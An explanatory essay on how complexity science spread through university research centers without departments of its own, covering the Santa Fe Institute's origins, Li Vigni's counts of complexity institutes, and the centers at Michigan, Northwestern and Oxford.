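# How complexity science spread through universities without departments of its own

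## What is complexity science, and what does a department do for a field?

Complexity science is a field in which researchers model complex systems, mostly with mathematics and computers. A complex system has many interacting parts, and its collective behavior is hard to predict from the individual parts. Examples include epidemics, cities, financial markets, ecosystems and immune systems. The field got its name and much of its identity from the Santa Fe Institute (SFI), a private research institute that a group of senior scientists founded in New Mexico in 1984. Very few universities have a department of complexity science. Most complexity scientists are professors of physics, computer science, biology or another established subject who also belong to a center for complex systems.

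### An epidemic as a complex system

Suppose a town has 10,000 people, each in close contact with exactly four others chosen at random. Someone with a disease has a one in four chance of passing it to each contact. The first patient infects one other person on average (4 × 0.25). Everyone who catches it later has only three contacts left to infect, because the fourth is the person they caught it from, so each later case leads to an average of 0.75 new ones. The outbreak therefore dwindles, infecting five people on average, including the first.

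A second town has the same disease, population and average of four contacts per person, but 90% of its people have two contacts each and the other 10% have 22. That 10% accounts for 55% of all contacts (2.2 out of the average of 4), so a disease that spreads along a randomly picked contact has a 55% chance of reaching one of them, who then has 21 others to infect. Otherwise it reaches someone with only one other contact. On average, a new case has 0.55 × 21 + 0.45 × 1 = 12 onward contacts and infects three people. Many outbreaks still die out, since the first patient probably has only two contacts, but an outbreak that takes hold reaches about a third of the town.

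Both towns have the same germ and the same average resident, but they differ in their pattern of contacts. Complexity scientists call that pattern emergent because it is a property of the town as a whole. In *Complexity sciences* (2021), the sociologist Fabrizio Li Vigni gives a stronger version of the field's own definition, under which emergent properties cannot be deduced from the microscopic level. The example does not meet that definition, since anyone with the full list of contacts could work out the result. Li Vigni also notes that the definition is vague enough to cover nearly anything.

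In network science, researchers treat the town as points joined by links and study the effects of the pattern of links. The arithmetic above works because the contacts stay fixed. Real people stay home when their friends fall ill, and then a short formula is seldom enough. A researcher can instead write an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which each of the 10,000 residents follows rules, such as seeing nobody for a week if two contacts are sick, and watch what the rules produce together. John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, explained the idea in public lectures that the Santa Fe Institute (1994) reported in its *Bulletin*. He opened with New York's food supply. The city holds about a week's worth of food and has no central planner, yet shoppers reliably find what they want.

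Such models have a known weakness, which the same issue of the *Bulletin* illustrates with foraging ants. Quite different rules for individual ants can produce much the same colony behavior, so a simulation that looks right may rest on the wrong rules. A modeler learns something when two rival models produce different behavior. If only the simulated ants with a simple memory distribute themselves properly among several food sources, memory probably matters.

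### The new science and the retreat from it

SFI grew out of weekly discussions that George Cowan, a chemist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, started with senior colleagues in 1982. One of them, the physicist Darragh Nagle, later recalled that they were asking which initiative of theirs would "lead to a new science". The physicist Murray Gell-Mann told Dillon (2001), in *Review of the Santa Fe Institute*, that he had wanted a "grand synthesis" on the scale of plate tectonics or biological evolution. Holland was still saying "We are in search of a theory" ten years after the founding. The plans for the institution were just as ambitious. According to the institute's own history, *Conception to birth* by John German, the founders wanted to grant doctorates and have no departments, and a 1984 vision statement called for an endowment of about $250 million. The budget for 1985 was $83,000. The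 founders formally dropped the plan only after 1991, and SFI remained a small institute that relies largely on visitors.

*From Complexity to Perplexity*, an article by the science journalist John Horgan in the June 1995 *Scientific American*, reported that some of SFI's own people doubted a unified theory of complex systems was possible. Melanie Mitchell, a former student of Holland's at the institute, said of the goal, "I don't even know what that would mean." The biologist John Maynard Smith called artificial life, the branch that studies lifelike computer programs, "basically a fact-free science". Li Vigni writes that the article did great damage to SFI's image, that its boards then pushed some people out, and that the institute officially gave up the search for a general theory. Its members turned to narrower theories that still crossed subjects, on contagion, aging or the growth of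 cities. Dillon, who interviewed the staff six years later, heard a milder account. The new president, Ellen Goldberg, thought many of the accusations were off-base and responded by stressing rigor more and briefing journalists more carefully. Horgan's interviews suggest that the doubts existed before he arrived, so the article may have hastened the retreat from a general theory more than it caused it.

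### What a department controls, and what a center controls

The field had no doctorate of its own or large permanent staff, so it depended on universities to employ its people. David Pines, another of SFI's founders, told German that universities were "ill-equipped to nurture emerging new fields". This is largely because of how they divide power. A department normally hires professors and decides whether to give them tenure, a permanent post after a trial period of several years. A center gathers researchers around a subject and usually leaves it to departments to employ them. The details vary by university and country, but North American research universities typically divide power as follows.

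| | Department | Center |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Chooses its own professors, with the dean's approval | Hires postdoctoral researchers and staff; usually needs a department in order to hire a professor |
| Tenure | Its tenured professors vote first on each case | Has no vote in most cases, though it may send an opinion |
| Degrees | Runs degree programs in its own subject, often up to the doctorate | Usually has none, but may offer a certificate |
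| Required courses | Decides what its students must take | Offers electives, often with teachers on loan from departments |
| Budget | Receives money every year, most of it for salaries | Lives on grants, gifts and university funds that come up for renewal |
| University affairs | Has a voice through its head and its professors' votes | Has a director who reports to a dean or a research office, usually without a vote for the center |

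These powers reinforce one another. A required course fills every year whether or not the subject is in fashion. Full courses justify professors' posts and pay for teaching assistants, who are mostly the department's own doctoral students. When a professor retires, the department can argue for keeping the post and fill it with someone from the same subject. None of this is guaranteed, and deans do take posts away, but a department starts each year with people and money, while a center whose main grant runs out may have only a director, a website and a seminar series.

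The people who vote on tenure also decide what counts as good work. When a physicist who models epidemics comes up for tenure, other physicists vote, and they may admire the model but question how much physics it contains.

Universities have several arrangements for people who work across this line. An affiliate is a professor employed by a department who also belongs to a center, usually without pay from it. The core faculty are the smaller group of professors who run the center, and some of them hold part of their post there. A joint appointment divides one post between two units, which share its salary, duties or title. If one unit is a center, the other is normally the professor's tenure home. Students can earn a graduate certificate by taking a short set of courses, which the university records alongside a degree in another subject, so an ecologist with a certificate in complex systems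 still applies for jobs as an ecologist.

SFI itself relied mostly on affiliates. Horgan counted six full-time researchers in Santa Fe and 50 "external faculty" employed elsewhere. Holland, one of the institute's leading figures, held appointments at Michigan in two departments, psychology and computer science and engineering. Neither department was devoted to complex systems, but together they gave him a full career at Michigan.

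Complexity institutes are cheap. Li Vigni (2025), in *The Santa Fe Institute's Economic and Geographical Influence on the Computational Bent*, points out that they need few permanent members, no heavy machinery and little more than office space, so they are fairly easy to set up even in times of austerity. By 2012 there were more than sixty. Because a university commits so few resources to a center, it can also close one without dismissing any tenured professors.

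### Whether a field can reproduce itself

Sociologists and historians of science judge whether a field is a discipline by whether it can reproduce itself, by training people and then employing them. The quality of its ideas has little to do with it. Martin Guntau and Hubert Laitko, in a chapter of Woodward and Cohen's *World views and scientific discipline formation* (1991), describe the function of a discipline's institutions as "preserving the permanence of the disciplinary activity through reproduction of its potential". Yves Gingras (1991), in *L'institutionnalisation de la recherche en milieu universitaire et ses effets*, modeled how disciplines form inside universities and argued that describing this process as "professionalization", as is usual, misses what is specific to it. Drawing on Gingras and others, Li Vigni uses the working criterion that a discipline certifies skills that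 particular jobs then require.

The most exact definition of a discipline comes from Stephen Turner, whom Björn Hammarfelt quotes in an encyclopedia entry on disciplines for the International Society for Knowledge Organization. Turner's definition has two conditions. People with a degree in the subject must hold the posts that carry the power to grant that degree, and the universities that offer it must take one another's students. Both conditions are necessary. If SFI's founders had raised the $250 million they wanted, SFI would have offered a doctorate in complexity, but the field would still not have been a discipline, because no other university was hiring people with that doctorate. Jerry Jacobs, whom Hammarfelt also cites, further requires that a discipline have degree-granting departments at a large number of colleges and universities. That requirement might exclude astronomy, so it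 seems better to treat size as a matter of degree.

Complexity science fits none of these versions well. Li Vigni finds that only a few degree courses and doctoral programs use it as their main label, and that researchers still identify academically with their home subjects. He instead calls the field a "scientific platform", a meeting point for specialties that remain based elsewhere.

The test arguably measures administration and leaves out knowledge. Hammarfelt more or less grants this, describing disciplines as above all social and organizational units, but his examples show why administration matters. On Kurt Danziger's account, psychology took in personality, motivation and various applied fields much faster than it could connect them intellectually, and it continued as a rather incoherent discipline. Stephen Toulmin held that when a discipline's theory fails, its institutions keep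 it going until a new theory arrives. Complexity science had hardly any departments when it lost its general theory in the mid-1990s, so by Toulmin's reasoning it should have been in serious danger.

Complexity science survived, perhaps partly because other disciplines produce more people than they can place. Cosma Shalizi describes this surplus in *The Genealogy of Complexity* (2021), a set of notes he first drafted in 2003. He is a statistical physicist who trained at SFI, and he says he cannot claim to be neutral. In his calculation, a professor who supervises one doctoral student at a time, for five years each, produces six successors in a thirty-year career, or growth of roughly 6% a year. Professorships do not multiply at that rate for long, so a discipline must send its surplus into industry or find new subjects that somebody will pay its members to study. Shalizi thinks this is one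 reason so many physicists moved into studying markets, evolution and social networks. He only outlines the argument and does not test it against hiring data.

If he is right, complexity science didn't need its own departments to produce researchers because it could rely on those of physics and neighboring fields. But those departments still decided whom to appoint, which work to reward and what to teach the next group of students. How can a field last if other departments hire and promote its people?

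## How did complexity centers spread, and why did the growth slow?

A field without departments can still grow by adding centers. In his 2021 article, Li Vigni counted a couple of complexity institutes worldwide in 1980 and about sixty in 2010. The last column of this table shows the increase in each period divided by the period's length.

| Period | Institutes at the start and end | Average added per year |
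|---|---|---|
| 1980–1994 | 2 to just over 10 | 0.6 |
| 1994–2001 | 10 to 20 | 1.4 |
| 2001–2005 | 20 to 40 | 5 |
| 2005–2010 | 40 to 60 | 4 |

The number of complexity centers doubled in the four years after 2001, which Li Vigni thinks was very likely due to the success of network science. Growth slowed from 19% a year to about 8% after 2005, although these figures are too round to rely on heavily. The number leveled off after 2010, and he suspects it has since begun to fall because some centers have closed.

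### How far to trust the count

Li Vigni's source is an approximate list by Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur. In *It's Been 10 Years*, Wolfram (2012) plotted complexity institutes by founding date and warned that he had doubtless missed some excellent ones. Half of the institutes he found gave no founding date, so the plot could not include them. If Li Vigni took his totals from that plot, the real number in 2012 was nearer 120.

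The list stops in May 2012, which is a bigger problem for anyone studying the slowdown. It covers barely two years of the supposed plateau, and the newest centers are probably the easiest to miss in such a search. Li Vigni's evidence for the later decline came partly from a quick look online, where he found three institutes, in Taiwan, China and Australia, that no longer seemed active.

Newer lists don't settle the matter. The Santa Fe Institute's online directory, Complexity Explorer, had 44 entries under "Center or Institute" in November 2026. It omits the institutes in Paris and Lyon but still includes two British centers that have stopped training doctoral students. In *Charting a Course for "Complexity"* (2021), Wolfram put the number of institutes "nominally focused on complexity" at perhaps a thousand. The difference must come largely from what each compiler chose to include. The rapid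 growth of the early 2000s is probably real, since it is large and fits what people in the field remember, but the plateau is less certain.

### Six kinds of center

Li Vigni visited about a dozen institutes in Europe and the United States and sorted complexity centers into six types, mainly by their relationship to SFI.

- Some had a tradition of their own before SFI existed. Two philosophers, Jean-Pierre Dupuy and Jean-Marie Domenach, founded a center for applied epistemology at France's École Polytechnique in 1982. It has since closed.
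- Others follow SFI closely, both in their research and in looking to companies and foundations for money. The physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam founded the New England Complex Systems Institute on this pattern in 1996.
- The institutes in Paris and Lyon place themselves in SFI's tradition but live mainly on public money. They have dropped some of SFI's approaches and added new ones.
- At the Illinois Institute of Technology in Chicago, two chemical engineers took ideas from SFI but set up a different kind of organization in 2003. Their modelers work with laboratory and industrial experimenters.
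- For some groups "complex systems" is mostly a convenient name for a mixed team. Li Vigni's examples include the Namur Institute for Complex Systems in Belgium.
- The Max Planck Institute for the Physics of Complex Systems in Dresden owes nothing to SFI. Its idea of complexity comes from statistical and condensed matter physics, which deal with the joint behavior of huge numbers of particles. Physicists in those fields were already using the term in the 1970s, with no plan to found a new discipline.

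The borders between these types are blurry. Li Vigni also lists a Brussels center among those that preceded SFI, although it opened in 1991. He is presumably thinking of the earlier work of the chemist Ilya Prigogine, around whom the center formed.

The classification matters because SFI's leaders have claimed much of the credit for the spread. Jerry Sabloff (2014), then SFI's president, wrote in a Santa Fe newspaper that there were dozens of such centers and that current or former SFI researchers had founded many of them. Li Vigni agrees that SFI inspired many centers, but the Dresden physicists would be doing much the same work if it had never existed. Wolfram has a rival claim. He started a complex systems center at the University of Illinois in 1986 and says he had encouraged SFI to take up the subject while it was getting started. SFI's founders had certainly been undecided, as some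 wanted an institute for artificial intelligence and others preferred cognitive science or the life sciences.

Wolfram also writes that many people adopted the complexity label to make work they had been doing for years look modern. But it also gave researchers at the same university who had never met a reason to talk, and sometimes to start an institute together. That would help explain centers like Namur's, whose members need a shared name more than they need a theory in common.

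### Who carried the idea

In his 2025 article, Li Vigni traces several routes from Santa Fe to other cities. The most direct was through SFI's external professors, who keep their posts at their own universities, typically spend a few weeks a year at the institute, and can introduce its methods when they return. The computer scientist Michel Morvan was an external professor from 2004 to 2013 and helped launch the Lyon institute in 2005. Ricard Solé became an external professor in 1997 and founded the Complex Systems Lab in Barcelona in 1998.

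Both centers opened about a year after their founders' appointments. This timing fits with external professors taking SFI's approach home, but also with SFI having picked people who were already planning a center.

Books and papers reached people who had no post at SFI. Paul Bourgine, an engineer, had followed the institute's work since its early days. He tried and failed to set up a French equivalent in the 1990s, then succeeded in Paris the following decade (Li Vigni's two articles give different dates, 2003 and 2005). The chemical engineers in Chicago, Ali Cinar and Fouad Teymour, also read SFI's publications and applied the institute's methods to engineering and biomedical problems.

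Complexity centers also spread through joint research projects. Timoteo Carletti, the founder of the Namur institute, had worked with former SFI members in the early 2000s on a European project run from Venice. The institute therefore had a personal link to Santa Fe, even though Li Vigni classes it as using the complexity label for convenience.

Finally, complexity science spread through students who went home from SFI's summer schools. More than a thousand people attended the schools between 1988 and 2010, and Li Vigni met some of them years later at the institutes he visited. Schools that SFI ran in Eastern Europe, Asia and South America led indirectly to new institutes there.

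Much of this evidence comes from interviews Li Vigni held with the founders between 2015 and 2017, often more than a decade after the events. Founders may overstate the influence of a famous institute, or understate it to look original. The dates of the external professorships are more reliable, and they make Lyon and Barcelona the best-supported cases.

### Why a center cost so little

None of these founders had to persuade a university to create a department or pay for a large permanent staff. Most of a center's associates come for a short stay or return for a few weeks each year, so a center can list dozens of well-known people on its website while employing only a handful.

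Equipment is cheap too. In 2001 SFI's technology director built the institute's first computing cluster from 24 machines, in a room without special cooling. Its 2013 replacement cost $50,000. SFI spent between $220,000 and $250,000 a year on technology in 2019 and 2020, about 2% of a $12 million budget. Testing a model can take hundreds of thousands of simulation runs, but a center can rent computing time instead of buying machines.

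SFI's founders first imagined a much larger institute, with its own professors and laboratories. One planning document from 1984 set a target of $230 million, including $80 million for forty professorships, $60 million for a hundred other scientists, and $20 million for laboratories, offices and seminar rooms. Gell-Mann said at a founding meeting that the institute would do experimental and observational work as well as theory. SFI's annual budget passed $1 million by 1988 and settled at around $12 million in the early 2000s, about a twentieth of the plan's total target.

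### The neighbors and the laboratory ban

Li Vigni argues that this shortage of money, together with a dispute over a mansion, helped make complexity science a field of computer models. SFI had worked in a former convent and then in temporary quarters. In 1993 it tried to buy the mansion, in the hills above Santa Fe, with money from George Cowan. Residents objected that an institute would bring traffic and spoil the green surroundings. Some suspected that SFI was a government think tank that would soon expand, and others worried about who would get the building if SFI went broke.

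The institute's leaders promised to hold large events elsewhere, and many residents wrote to the mayor in support. The city approved the purchase on the condition that SFI build no student dormitories, keep to the local adobe style, and have no laboratories. SFI's vice president, Bruce Abell, told the city that the institute's only experiments took place "on whiteboards and computers".

The ban probably did less than the lack of money to keep SFI from having a laboratory. By 1993 SFI had gone nine years without one, and Abell said it had no plans for one. Daniel Stein, a physicist who worked at SFI in its early years, told Li Vigni that experiments would have cost far more than the founders could raise, and that the agreement with the city likely ended any remaining chance of a laboratory. Santa Fe's planning rules can't directly explain why the centers in Barcelona and Paris had no laboratories.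 Their founders may have copied SFI, or may also have lacked money for equipment.

Li Vigni gives a third cause, the background of the people involved. The founders were physicists and chemists, several of whom had used computer simulation in nuclear research. Of 26 SFI researchers and students listed for 2001, 19 came from physics, mathematics or computer science, four from the life sciences and two from economics. People with this training might well have chosen computer models even if a laboratory had been available.

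Complexity scientists usually give a simpler explanation, that the subject requires computers. Li Vigni replies that scientists in other fields had long studied cities, ecosystems and economies without relying on simulation alone. He is right that simulation was not the only option, but many complexity models could not have run without cheap computers.

The low-cost model left out experiments and field observation, and left little room for surveys, interviews and long stays with the people under study. Some visitors felt the imbalance. George Gumerman, an archaeologist of the American Southwest, wrote to Gell-Mann after a workshop to question the assumption that archaeologists would improve if only they learned about complexity from SFI's experts. After Horgan's article, SFI tried to compensate by working with experimenters elsewhere, and its 1996 call for postdoctoral researchers favored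 applicants who would also collect data at another institution. A few centers collect data and build models themselves. At BioEmergences, a laboratory outside Paris, researchers film developing organisms under advanced microscopes and build simulations from what they see.

The forty professorships may have been the greater loss for the field's long-term position in universities, because the centers that copied SFI, like SFI itself, rarely had permanent jobs to offer.

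### Why some centers ended

One explanation for the slowdown is that complexity went out of fashion. A biophysicist in Cologne told Li Vigni that his group had considered putting "complexity" in a project's title but decided against it because the word was "too oversold". Another explanation is a loss of funding. The European Commission spent more than €100 million on complex systems projects from 2004 to 2015, but that program ended too late to cause a plateau in 2010. The closures suggest that smaller, local grants mattered more.

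The complexity center at the University of Warwick, in England, grew almost entirely from grants. In 2006 the university won national research council support for six new faculty posts in complexity science, which it associated with departments such as mathematics, physics and computer science. A second grant, initially for five years, paid for a doctoral training center and three more permanent staff. By 2018 the university was celebrating the tenth intake of students to its two doctoral centers in the field. The later one had a different name. UKRI's *EPSRC Centre for Doctoral Training in Mathematics for Real-World Systems II*, the public record of a grant to renew it, describes research on epidemics, industrial processes and systems that combine people and technology. These are typical subjects for complexity science, but the title mentions only mathematics. The university says its Centre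 for Complexity Science is not currently recruiting students.

Warwick's history partly supports both explanations. The doctoral program dropped the label while similar research continued, as one would expect if the word had lost its appeal. But the program had also depended from the start on grants that had to be renewed. The new professors at least had ties to ordinary departments, where they could keep working whatever happened to the center.

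The University of Southampton has also closed its doctoral training center in complex systems simulation. The university says the center fulfilled its mission, and its students did write theses on subjects as different as the feeding patterns of flamingos in Kenya and magnetic data storage. But a department that had trained its students well would normally keep admitting new ones.

Australia had two national centers, both with funding from the Australian Research Council. The website of the ARC Centre for Complex Systems (2009) now has a notice saying it is no longer maintained, and the center is one of the three institutes that Li Vigni found inactive. The other center was for the mathematics and statistics of complex systems (MASCOS). Its Queensland branch opened in 2004 inside a school of physical sciences, and MASCOS also had money from the state government and the University of Queensland.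 A page in the University of Melbourne's directory of researchers, *Arc Centre of Excellence for Mathematics and Statistics of Complex Systems*, lists the funding period as 2008 to 2010 and marks it as completed.

Complexity centers at Warwick and in Australia got most of their money from research councils, for limited periods. Such grants can fund many new centers in one decade and leave many of them up for renewal in the next, so the number of centers may stop growing even if universities are as interested as before. But these cases are too few to show that this happened worldwide, and many surviving centers also depend on grants.

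### Centers that opened or grew

The founding of large new centers after 2010 suggests that complexity was more than a fashion. The clearest example is the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna. According to the Wikipedia article *Complexity Science Hub Vienna*, three Austrian universities and a national technology institute founded it in 2015, and it started work the next year. The Complexity Science Hub (2026) reports that it has grown from three scientists in 2016 to 80 researchers from nearly 30 countries. It moved into a former Rothschild palace in 2025.

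The hub is unusual among complexity centers in how many people it employs. Complexity Science Hub's *CSH Inbrief 2025* (2025) lists 84 resident scientists, 89 external ones and 45 associates, plus more than 80 visitors during the year. Leaving out the visitors, 39% of its scientists are resident, compared with 11% of SFI's researchers when Horgan counted them in 1995. About a third of the Vienna researchers are doctoral students, according to Complexity Science Hub's *About Us*, so the comparison is somewhat too favorable to Vienna. Even so, the hub has a much larger staff of its own than the standard model requires.

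Other complexity centers also appear active. Giorgio Parisi, who won a Nobel Prize in physics in 2021, is chief scientist of the International Research Center of Complexity Sciences at Beihang University in Beijing. Northwestern University's business school has a Ryan Institute on Complexity, and Queen Mary University of London scheduled weekly seminars at its Centre for Complex Systems in November 2026. Without a new census, we can't tell whether such centers outnumber those that have closed since 2012. But the strong version of the fashion theory looks wrong, because institutions are still paying for complexity research under that name.

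Vienna's funding may be as important as its size. The hub's eleven members are ten universities and research institutes and the national chamber of commerce. It also receives grants from Austrian and European agencies, and its funders and partners include several ministries, the central bank and a steel company. It still depends on grants, but losing any one of them should hurt it less than a research council's decision could hurt Warwick.

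## How do the centers at Michigan, Northwestern and Oxford work?

The University of Michigan, Northwestern University and the University of Oxford each opened a complexity center between 1999 and 2004 and drew its members from ordinary departments. The centers at Michigan and Northwestern are still active in late 2026. Oxford's appears to have stopped around 2016, although complexity research continues at the university under other names.

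### Michigan: from a discussion group to a center

Michigan's center grew out of a discussion group that had no way to hire anyone. Arthur Burks, Robert Axelrod, Michael Cohen and John Holland began meeting in the 1980s and called themselves BACH, after their initials. The Center for the Study of Complex Systems' *History* lists later members from biology, microbiology and cognitive science. One of them was Melanie Mitchell, who in Horgan's article questioned the search for a general theory.

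In 1999 the University of Michigan's office of the vice president for research turned an informal program into the Center for the Study of Complex Systems. Its first director was Carl Simon, who worked in mathematics and public policy. In July 2005 the center moved into the College of Literature, Science, and the Arts, which includes departments as different as physics, sociology and English.

The move was probably as important as the founding, because a college hires professors, while a research office typically pays for projects and events. By 2013 the center was recruiting in its own name. The University of Michigan's *Job Announcement* (2013) invited applications for an assistant professor of complex systems, with a doctorate in anything from engineering to political science. The university's *Promotions for Regental Approval* (2016) grouped the center with LSA's departments.

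The center's size is less certain. According to its history page, it has eight core faculty and 32 affiliates, and more than half of them help with grant proposals, research groups or administration. The figures are undated, but the group photograph beside them is from 2018. An undated university listing, *Center for the Study of Complex Systems*, gives "more than 50 participating faculty". The two counts may not cover the same kind of member, so the safest estimate is 40 to 60 professors, most of them affiliates.

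The core faculty in 2018 came from information, mathematics, public policy, physics, sociology, political science and ecology. Four of the nine people named, including one who had retired, had posts in physics.

### A joint appointment at Michigan

Most centers have no vote on tenure, but a professor at Michigan can have tenure in complex systems. The university's Board of Regents approves promotions each May. The lists for 2024 and 2026 include five professors with complex systems in their titles. The University Record, the university's newspaper, published both lists under the title *Regents approve faculty promotions*.

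| Professor | Promoted | Has tenure in | Also a professor, without tenure, in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luis Zaman | 2026 | Ecology and evolutionary biology; complex systems | – |
| Elizabeth Bruch | 2026 | Sociology; complex systems | – |
| Jordan Horowitz | 2024 | Biophysics; complex systems | Physics |
| Daniel Romero | 2026 | Information | Electrical engineering and computer science; complex systems |
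| Marisa Eisenberg | 2024 | Epidemiology | Complex systems; mathematics |

Zaman, Bruch and Horowitz have their other tenured post inside LSA. Romero and Eisenberg have theirs in the School of Information and the School of Public Health. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but sharing a tenured post is presumably easier when the same dean is responsible for both halves. If so, the center gained more by joining a large college than it could have by staying with the research office.

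The center also kept Zaman after supporting him early in his career. He was a fellow there in 2018 and received tenure in 2026. In his other department, according to its *Procedures for Evaluation for Tenure and Promotion to Associate Professor*, the heads of all the units involved write a joint letter to each new professor with a shared post, explaining how the tenure review will work. The terms of Zaman's letter are not public, but the university's general rules show how a post like his would normally work. Suppose that he has half his post in each unit and that full-time professors in both teach four courses a year (both numbers are invented).

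Each unit would then pay half of his salary. In its guidelines for joint appointments, the University of Michigan (2004) recommends dividing research funds in the same proportions. The units should also agree in advance how to divide any revenue from his research. One unit acts as the "administrative home", which coordinates his reviews and handles most of the paperwork.

He would owe each unit two courses, since under the guidelines his workload should match the fractions and be no heavier in total than a colleague's. If he teaches network science as a single course that both units list in their catalogs, the department and the center could each want to count it toward their two. The university asks them to coordinate teaching and discuss such courses beforehand, but it has no formula for dividing the credit.

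Under *Chapter 6* of the University of Michigan's faculty handbook, if only one unit can give tenure, its rules usually govern the review. If both can, each usually follows its own rules in making its decision. Zaman has tenure in both units, so ecologists would normally have judged one half of his case and complexity scientists the other. The university prefers the units to agree on one joint process with the same documents and outside reviewers, partly so that the candidate doesn't feel subjected to "double jeopardy".

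When a center shares a tenured post with a department and has a say in the tenure decision, it can supply reviewers who understand interdisciplinary work as a whole. This helps the candidate because, according to the guidelines, specialists tend to break such work into pieces and judge each piece by the standards of their own subject. But the center's approval covers only its own share of the post, and the candidate still has to satisfy the department.

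Tenure also protects only the fraction of the post held in each unit. A professor with 50% in the center and 50% in a department has no automatic claim to a full post in either. The guidelines therefore recommend that one unit promise at the outset to take the professor on at 100% if he or she wants to change the arrangement. Michigan calls this a "right of retreat" but describes it only as desirable, so a new professor should ask about it.

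Affiliates usually need much less paperwork. They can hold what Michigan calls a "dry" appointment, with 0% of their working time and no salary from the unit. The University of Michigan's *Joint Academic Appointments Instructions* for 2026–27 don't require a written memorandum between the two units for such an appointment. The unit should still take some part in the person's tenure review, and either side can end the arrangement. A center loses these professors if their departments let them go.

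Even professors with tenure in complex systems may spend much of their time elsewhere. Horowitz's University of Michigan profile lists his office in the Chemistry Building. His post resembles one that the center and the university's biophysics program once advertised jointly in CoMSES Net's *Job Postings*, though it may not be the same one.

### How close Michigan's center is to a department

In August 2024 the center went further by advertising a post that could be joint with another unit or 100% in complex systems (University of Michigan, *Assistant Professor*, 2024). A professor appointed entirely in complex systems would depend on the center for everything a department normally provides.

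The center has also looked for posts outside its own budget. In a separate 2024 advertisement, it sought candidates for M-PACT, a university-wide program. Michigan and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, planned to spend $79 million on recruiting and supporting 30 new professors through the program, or about $2.6 million each. According to the University of Michigan's *Assistant Professor* advertisement for the 2027 intake, the center was again looking for people to nominate in October 2026.

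The program gives the center a chance to gain a professor it might not otherwise afford, but candidates must do research that suits NIH funding. Someone who models disease therefore has a better chance than someone who models financial markets. The center can also only nominate candidates, so it competes with the rest of the university for the posts.

Michigan's Center for the Study of Complex Systems has some of a department's most important powers without being one. It is part of a college, and it can share in tenure decisions, recruit professors, and offer a minor and a graduate certificate. It also appears to be doing well. The center reported that Mark Newman, a physicist in its core faculty, had won the 2026 John von Neumann Prize, the highest honor of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics. Newman belonged to the most recent version of the BACH group, so the center has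 kept some continuity with its founders while filling posts with younger people.

### Northwestern: two schools and a weekly seminar

Northwestern's institute has lasted almost as long without appointing any professors. Julio Ottino, a chemical engineer, and Daniel Diermeier, of the Kellogg School of Management, founded the Northwestern Institute on Complex Systems (NICO) in 2004. They had realized that theories of complex systems could apply across disciplines, according to the McCormick School of Engineering's *NICO Announces New Co-Director; New Administrative Home*.

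Like Michigan's center, NICO began under the vice president for research and moved after about six years. Since around 2010, Northwestern's engineering school, McCormick, and its business school, Kellogg, have run it jointly, each supplying a co-director. Four engineers have held the McCormick position in turn: William Kath, Kevin Lynch, Luis Amaral and, since February 2023, Daniel Abrams. Brian Uzzi, a professor of leadership who studies social networks, has been Kellogg's co-director since at least 2010.

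NICO's *Core Faculty* page lists 36 people, about as many as the "nearly three dozen" who took part around 2010. Thirteen are based in engineering, eleven in arts and sciences, five in the business school and four in communication. The other three are in medicine or education, and one of them also has a post in engineering. None has "complex systems" in their professorial title. Northwestern seems to use "core faculty" for the whole membership, most of whom would count as affiliates elsewhere, while Michigan uses it for a group of about eight.

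NICO does hire postdoctoral researchers. Ágnes Horvát was one from 2013 to 2015 and is now an associate professor of communication studies at Northwestern. Her career resembles Zaman's, except that the Michigan center could offer part of the permanent post itself, while NICO depended on the School of Communication to hire her.

Most of the institute's regular activities are inexpensive. Visiting researchers give talks at noon on Wednesdays, and a reading group discusses recent papers over lunch. Since 2017 NICO has also organized networking lunches where professors from different departments discuss new areas of research. An engineer and a sociologist who meet regularly at these events might start a project together, and the institute can then help them apply for money.

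This can lead to projects like one the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation recently funded for two years, in which a NICO team will follow ideas from when scientists say them aloud to the collaborations that result. The team's leader had never run a NICO project before, and both co-directors are on the team. NICO has not published figures on how many such projects began at its lunches or seminars, so it's hard to say how much the professors would have done without NICO.

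The institute's purpose has shifted since 2004. Its founders wanted to uncover "fundamental principles that govern complex systems", which sounds much like the Santa Fe Institute's early search for a general theory. NICO now says its mission is to start collaborations that use complexity, networks and artificial intelligence to address problems in society. The change suits a group whose members study subjects as different as gun violence and gut bacteria, because they can share methods without agreeing on principles. It also lets the institute benefit from interest in AI. But a center that follows each new subject may struggle to explain why it should be separate from, say, a data science institute.

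### Did the Ryan Institute help or compete?

In September 2023 Northwestern's business school announced a second complexity institute, funded by a $25 million gift from the Ryan family. Fore and Suarez (2023), in *Northwestern's Kellogg school is establishing a new $25 million institute*, reported that the Ryan Institute on Complexity would begin by studying social networks, the sources of invention and partnerships between people and machines. It would also have a "dry lab", where researchers would work on computers, largely with language models.

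If Kellogg invested the whole gift and spent 4% to 5% of it a year, the institute would have $1 million to $1.25 million annually. That would pay for several researchers and their computing but equal only about a tenth of the Santa Fe Institute's budget. The school may be spending the gift faster.

Uzzi co-directs both NICO and the new Ryan Institute. The Ryan Institute's other co-directors, the economist Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang, who studies how science works, belong to NICO's core faculty. This overlap makes it easy for the Ryan Institute to support NICO's projects, and its founders promised to work across the whole university.

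The Ryan Institute may also compete with NICO. Uzzi now has to divide his time, and Wang also directs the Northwestern Innovation Institute and a center for the science of science. The Ryan Institute's first three subjects closely match its leaders' own research, which they could already pursue through NICO. And the donors gave their money to one school, so the engineers who help run NICO presumably have little control over how it is spent.

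So far NICO shows no sign of decline. In November 2026 its Wednesday talks were continuing, it was advertising for postdoctoral researchers, and it had the new Sloan award. Its recent news included research on power grids and on the rhythm of flashing fireflies, subjects that a business school would be unlikely to take over. But this activity doesn't prove that the gift strengthened NICO, and neither institute appears to have published whether Ryan money pays for any of NICO's staff or projects. The gift most likely expanded complexity research at Northwestern as a whole, mostly in the business school, and left NICO roughly unchanged.

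### Oxford: a center on short grants

Oxford's center, CABDyN (Complex Agent-Based Dynamic Networks), started in 2003 to coordinate complexity research across the university. It had an impressive membership but much less secure finances. Its two directors, Felix Reed-Tsochas and Janet Smart, worked at the Saïd Business School. Reed-Tsochas had trained as a physicist and applied network models to banks, supply chains and social media.

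The CABDyN Complexity Centre had researchers in more than ten departments. According to *CABDyN Management Structure*, the board that oversaw its science had eleven members, whose specialties included computing, plant sciences, statistics, engineering and experimental psychology. Its international advisers included Newman from Michigan, Uzzi from Northwestern and Geoffrey West from the Santa Fe Institute. It also had industrial advisers from IBM and the British telecommunications company BT.

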